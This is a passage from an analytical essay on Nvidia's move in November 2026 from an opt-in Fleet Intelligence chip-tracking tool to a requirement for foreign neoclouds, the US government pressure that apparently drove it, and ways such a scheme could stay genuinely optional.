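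The two accounts may describe different things, since Nvidia could store a customer's data without having permission to look at it. Nvidia does say that it collects anonymous data about faults from all its users. A US court could also order Nvidia, as an American company, to hand over the data it stores. A foreign neocloud would generally have no Fourth Amendment right to stop this, nor would its customers, who may not know that the agent is running.

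Under the requirement of 30 November, neoclouds outside the United States will also have to provide location information for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nothing in the announcement suggests that officials would receive a continuous feed, but a neocloud will no longer be able to withhold the information when the Commerce Department asks for it.

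### From opt-in to requirement

Jacobs predicted that an opt-in tool would do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia limited that choice in two steps.

| | December 2025 | 6 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to enrol | Nobody | Cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official Nvidia partners | Neoclouds outside the United States |
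| What refusal costs | Loss of the monitoring service | Loss of Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to chips | Not disclosed |
| Who can still refuse freely | Everyone | Companies elsewhere, and those that do not want partner status | American neoclouds, and apparently other kinds of owner |

The partner scheme was the more familiar kind of pressure. A cloud company could still buy chips without the official label, but the label brought preferred access, which is valuable when chips are scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia had not clarified whether the requirement would extend beyond the region, which it did less than four weeks later.

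Nvidia has given no starting date for the second step. It has also not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling chips to a neocloud that refused to comply. Like Clipper's escrow, the software would then be optional only in that a buyer who disliked it could buy something else.

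Owners still have some control over the machines they already have. Nvidia's *Usage* describes a single command that an operator can use to "unenroll" a server. The agent then stops sending data to Nvidia, but the chips keep working. A neocloud that left the scheme might lose its next shipment, but it could still use its present chips, which it could lose the use of if they needed a licence to run.

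As worded, the requirement does not cover American neoclouds, the large general cloud companies, or universities and other businesses that run their own chips. Two identical servers in the same building in Johor could therefore fall under different rules because one owner has its headquarters in Texas and the other in Kuala Lumpur. Fleet Intelligence also does not support gaming cards. Some of the exemptions are hard to explain if the aim is to prevent smuggling. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, which found restricted chips moving through purchases by research initiatives and shell companies. The requirement would not normally cover a research institute, and a shell company can avoid it by not calling itself a neocloud. The Chip Security Act would close most of these gaps because it covers exported data-centre chips regardless of who owns them.

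### Who pushed Nvidia

Unravelling among customers does not seem to have caused the change. By 30 November, over six months after its general release, Fleet Intelligence covered slightly more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the AI company xAI installed at one site in Memphis in 2024. If neoclouds had been rushing to prove their honesty, or if buyers had begun to avoid those that didn't, Nvidia would have had less need to compel anyone. The figure is not decisive, since six months is a short time and the software also has uses unrelated to proof.

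Norms among data-centre operators are also a poor explanation, because there is little sign that operators saw tracking as a normal duty before Nvidia imposed it. Norms in Washington were different. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman said that its members were "of one mind" on national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, wanted every exported chip to carry a tag showing its country, Eastland reported.

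The places where Nvidia imposed the requirement also suggest that it was responding to US export controls. It began in Southeast Asia, which officials regarded as the main smuggling route to China, and then extended the rule to the rest of the world outside the United States. If the demand had come from customers who wanted reliable suppliers, the rule would have applied to American neoclouds too, since their customers have the same interest.

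The timing fits as well:

- **March 2026.** Prosecutors accused an intermediary's associates of diverting servers to China, in a scheme that involved about $2.5 billion of purchases.
- **6 November.** News of the partner condition appeared, in a week when leading House Republicans asked to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.
- **12 to 23 November.** Huang resigned and returned after revelations about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling. US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which nobody has publicly proved, and Megaspeed denied wrongdoing.
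- **16 November.** Commerce announced its rule on remote access.
- **30 November.** Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, the day before Huang's first interview with House committees.
- **3 December.** Huang testified in public, and the Chip Security Act received its last approval for inclusion in the defence bill.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* called the announcement a major shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for lighter export controls. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reported that he then offered the senators Fleet Intelligence as a safeguard against diversion.

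It is much harder to tell which kind of government pressure mattered most. Besides the threat of the Act, Nvidia faced investigations, a hostile hearing and a new rule that obliged it to find out more about its customers. The first step, the partner condition, came before the rule and Huang's resignation, so neither can explain it, though both may have hastened the second step. On the day of the second step, the leader of the House Democrats told reporters that the defence bill should restrict exports of advanced technology to China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. By then Nvidia could expect some form of tracking to become law.

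Nvidia may also have wanted to influence how the law worked. Eastland described the Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", and Fleet Intelligence offers both. If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply, Nvidia would have a working system while its competitors were still designing theirs. No public document shows that this was its motive.

Nvidia's market power let it impose the requirement quickly and without legislation, because neoclouds had few other places to buy comparable chips. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) describes the company as trying to tighten supervision of its distributors while protecting its foreign sales. Its reason for imposing the requirement was thus probably government pressure.

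This supports some of the objections to optional controls better than others. Nvidia first tied a benefit to using a tool it had already built, and then apparently made the tool a condition of sale. Within a year, this justified the worries that benefits would depend on accepting the controls and that existing tools would be easy to mandate. There is less evidence that operators who didn't report had come under suspicion or that operators' norms had changed. Nvidia's critics and customers most feared that the software would gain the power to disable chips, but that did not happen during the year.

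### Keeping a scheme optional

A law can make refusal safer by forbidding others to penalise it. The American Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking workers to take a lie-detector test and from punishing those who refuse. The law makes it harder for honest workers to stand out by taking a test, just as the secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, but it also means that workers do not have to explain why they did not take one. A similar law for chips could bar suppliers from making sales depend on tracking software.

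A milder approach is to require proof but let the owner choose the method. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows inspections and signed company statements as well as signals. Owners have a real choice only if the methods cost about the same. If software cost a neocloud $10,000 a year and inspections cost $500,000, most companies would have to accept the software. Commerce or Nvidia could reduce the difference by paying for the inspections, and Commerce would also have to avoid making signals the only accepted proof.

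Silence is safer when many honest operators are silent too. The holdback that Google's engineers suggested for websites would have created such silence on purpose. It can also arise because some data centres have no outside connection and some older chips lack the right functions. If a fifth of the neoclouds in the earlier model cannot use the tool, for reasons unrelated to their scores, then at a cost of 5 only about 64 per cent of the others disclose, instead of 90 per cent, and a silent neocloud is worth about 31 instead of 5. This protection disappears if an official can find out who was able to use the tool and chose not to. Nvidia could often work this out, because it knows which generation of chips each customer bought.

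Fleet Intelligence combines a location function with detailed monitoring, so a neocloud that has to prove where its chips are may also store a year of records of its customers' activity on Nvidia's servers. Nvidia could offer a separate program that reported only a chip's identity and country, and keep the detailed monitoring voluntary. Neoclouds could also tell their customers that the Fleet Intelligence agent was running. A customer who objected could then look for another provider, though probably not easily in a country where every neocloud had to use it.

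Promises about future terms are weaker, since Nvidia changed its terms twice in a month. A contract could fix those terms for the life of the chips a customer has already bought, so that new conditions would apply only to new purchases. An expiry date in the Chip Security Act would serve the same purpose for government rules. Both would help owners more than a general assurance that the software is optional.

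These conditions protect owners, but several would also protect smugglers. If anyone can decline a location scheme without consequences, it will mostly record the chips of companies that have not moved them, and officials will learn something about the others only by treating refusal as suspicious. An optional scheme can still help honest companies, for example to obtain an exemption like RAND's, and it can help data centres find broken machines. But it is hard to catch people who are hiding chips without some compulsion, and admitting this would be fairer than relying on pressure to sign up.

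An open legal requirement would have some advantages for the companies affected, which could read it and comment on a draft. The rule would presumably state the penalties and apply equally to owners in the same position. Challenging an export-control decision in court is difficult, but a neocloud that Nvidia turns away has even less recourse, because it can usually complain only to Nvidia. Nvidia could offer some of these protections now by publishing what will happen to a neocloud that unenrols its servers and how it can contest the decision.
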